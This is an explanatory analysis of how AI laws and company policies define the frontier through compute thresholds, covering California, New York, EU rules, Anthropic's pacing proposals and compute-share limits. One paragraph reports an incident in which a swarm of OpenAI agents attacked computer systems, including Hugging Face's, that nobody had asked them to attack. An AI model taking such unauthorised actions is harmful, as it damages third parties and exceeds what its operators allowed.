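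The two men did not name the models or say which measure of the frontier they meant. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have been above it. He suggests that the Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 60 training tokens per parameter. By the formula above, training such a model would take 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If he is right, the California law still covers the Claude models that set public records in 2026, but not strong models just behind them.

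These models can stay below the threshold because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as needing less compute to reach the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. If a result takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

C(*t*) = 10²⁶ / 6^*t*.

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same result |
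|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 15 months | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If a capability today requires a model above California's threshold, a model below the EU's threshold could have it in about 15 months. This estimate is uncertain, and if the yearly gain were threefold, it would take 25 months.

Kaplan's forecast about staying at the frontier requires faster progress than this. If rivals triple their compute and improve their methods sixfold each year, their models improve as much as if compute alone had grown 18-fold. A developer with fixed compute would then need an 18-fold gain from methods each year to keep up. This could happen if AI greatly speeds up the developer's research, but it doesn't follow from the past trend.

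Counting later training puts some models over California's threshold, such as one that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It doesn't change the totals for the Claude models, because Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. New York dropped a clause on distillation that might have covered some of them, if Anthropic trained them on a larger model's outputs.

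The EU's lower threshold probably covers most of these Claude models, but it also misses some strong models. Epoch AI's rough compute estimates put GPT-5 above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it, although the two models are less than two ECI points apart. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

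An early draft of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. The legislature removed this power and instead asked the state's technology department for yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute.

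In summer 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that the incident escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

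### Fixed and relative thresholds

A lower threshold covers more models, and the number covered grows as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different rules would cover.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Over 10²⁶ operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
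| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The relative rule would cover about 60 models over the four years, which is within the range for the fixed threshold of 10²⁶. But the relative rule would cover a steady number each year, while each fixed threshold would cover more new models every year. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

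Whether the threshold should rise depends on the purpose of the rule. If a regulator wants to supervise only the leading developers, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. If the aim is to catch every model that could, for example, help build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, by a factor of six each year on Ho and colleagues' estimate. A single compute threshold can't serve both purposes for long. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which note that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

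A relative compute threshold is also a poor guide to which models are most capable. Nesov guesses that the next large Claude model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to train. Once it exists, a rule that covers models trained with at least a tenth as much compute would start at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule would exclude every Claude model that California's law already excludes, plus any trained with between 1 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies also usually keep their training compute secret, so a developer could not know the threshold unless a regulator collected the figures and announced it.

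The same disagreement has arisen over a draft federal bill that treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, and warns that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

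Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the second argument, because some models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed threshold. But Kumar and Manning's forecast supports Sacks's concern about numbers. Lawmakers could address that concern by keeping the low compute threshold but exempting companies below a certain revenue, as California does for its stricter duties.

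### Rules that depend on a developer's rivals

The US government has not explained how it chooses models for its own testing, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses a compute threshold, a capability test, a list of companies or case-by-case judgement. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

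Some companies' policies depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, regardless of which company has the better model.

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that depends on where the frontier is. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company can still use it for safety and security work. As Parekh describes it, the rule would not apply if a rival already has a better model.

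To follow this rule strictly, Anthropic would need to know the field's internal frontier, but it can't test its rivals' unreleased models. The field's frontier is also the wrong comparison for a rule meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development too quickly. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 170, a rival's scores 177, and Anthropic then trains one that scores 176. The new model doesn't advance the field's frontier, but it gives Anthropic's researchers a tool six points better than their old one. A rule based on each company's own best model would cover the new model, and the company could check whether it applied without any information about its rivals.

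### Amodei's proposals for pacing

The 14-day wait is part of a larger plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable swarm might do. He saw little use in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

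The essay proposes three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. An exact definition of the frontier becomes necessary only when developers have to agree on the limits.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was published on 30 November and goes further towards a law. It sets out five principles, which Parekh reports would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. One of them, access for embedded evaluators, needs only a way to decide which companies those are. The other four need different measures.

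| Proposed rule | Measure it needs |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment when a frontier model enters training or internal use | Planned compute or a forecast of capability |
| Tests that can block a release or further internal training | Performance on specific dangerous tasks |
| A wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | Gain over the company's own best model |
| Capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety | A level of capability that means the same thing over time |

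The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic waits voluntarily. Anthropic released five leading models between April and November 2026, about one every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, a new model's waiting period would often not be over when its successor was ready, so researchers would usually have to work with an older model.

The law would also have to define "much more capable" with a number. If it required a wait only after a gain of at least three ECI points, a company could train six models in a row that each gained two, improving by 12 points without ever having to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this. Measurement error would remain a problem, since the uncertainty in a single model's score can be as large as the three-point gain.

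Capability thresholds are harder to set in advance, but companies would have less reason to cheat on them than on pretraining loss. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's argument that a company can make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't choose products by their loss. To look weak on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or falsify results, which auditors might discover. This argument is weaker for unreleased models, because they have no customers.

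Amodei wants such a federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, so the state definitions would remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and would accept only the narrowest limits on state laws about frontier models. A developer could then face a federal rule based on capability and state rules based on 10²⁶ operations, each covering models that the other does not.

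*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The delay requires no measure of the frontier because the company chose a date.

### Limits on research compute

Another proposal limits the resources that go into improving AI. Under Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), each company would log everything its chips do, classify the work as capabilities research or something else, and publish the shares, for example every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the published shares. In the paper's example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute and raises the share for serving customers to 51%.

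This approach avoids the problem with training thresholds because it applies whether a company spends its compute on one huge model or many efficient ones. But a limit on the share of compute weakens as the total grows. In the example, the cut leaves capabilities research with 30% of its former compute. If the company's total compute triples each year, capabilities research will be using as much compute as before in about 13 months. A cap on the number of operations would not have this weakness, although regulators would have to decide whether to give every company the same cap.

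The proposal needs to define capabilities research instead of the frontier. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather include harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but companies would then have no way to use their spare compute for safety.

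Companies would have strong reasons to disguise research or run it on outside computers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown given these incentives, but think that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so auditors could confirm a large cut much more easily than a small one.

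California lawmakers introduced SB 27 in early December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research, starting in April 2027. It would also make those developers wait before using a new frontier model to automate that research.

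To fall under SB 27, a developer must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The spending test probably excludes the most developers, since Kumar and Manning expect at least 103 models above that compute threshold by the end of 2028. A company that learns to train strong models with less compute could still meet both conditions, because one earlier model above 10²⁵ is enough and it may keep spending as much on research. The bill would not cover a small company that cheaply built a model as capable as those at the frontier.
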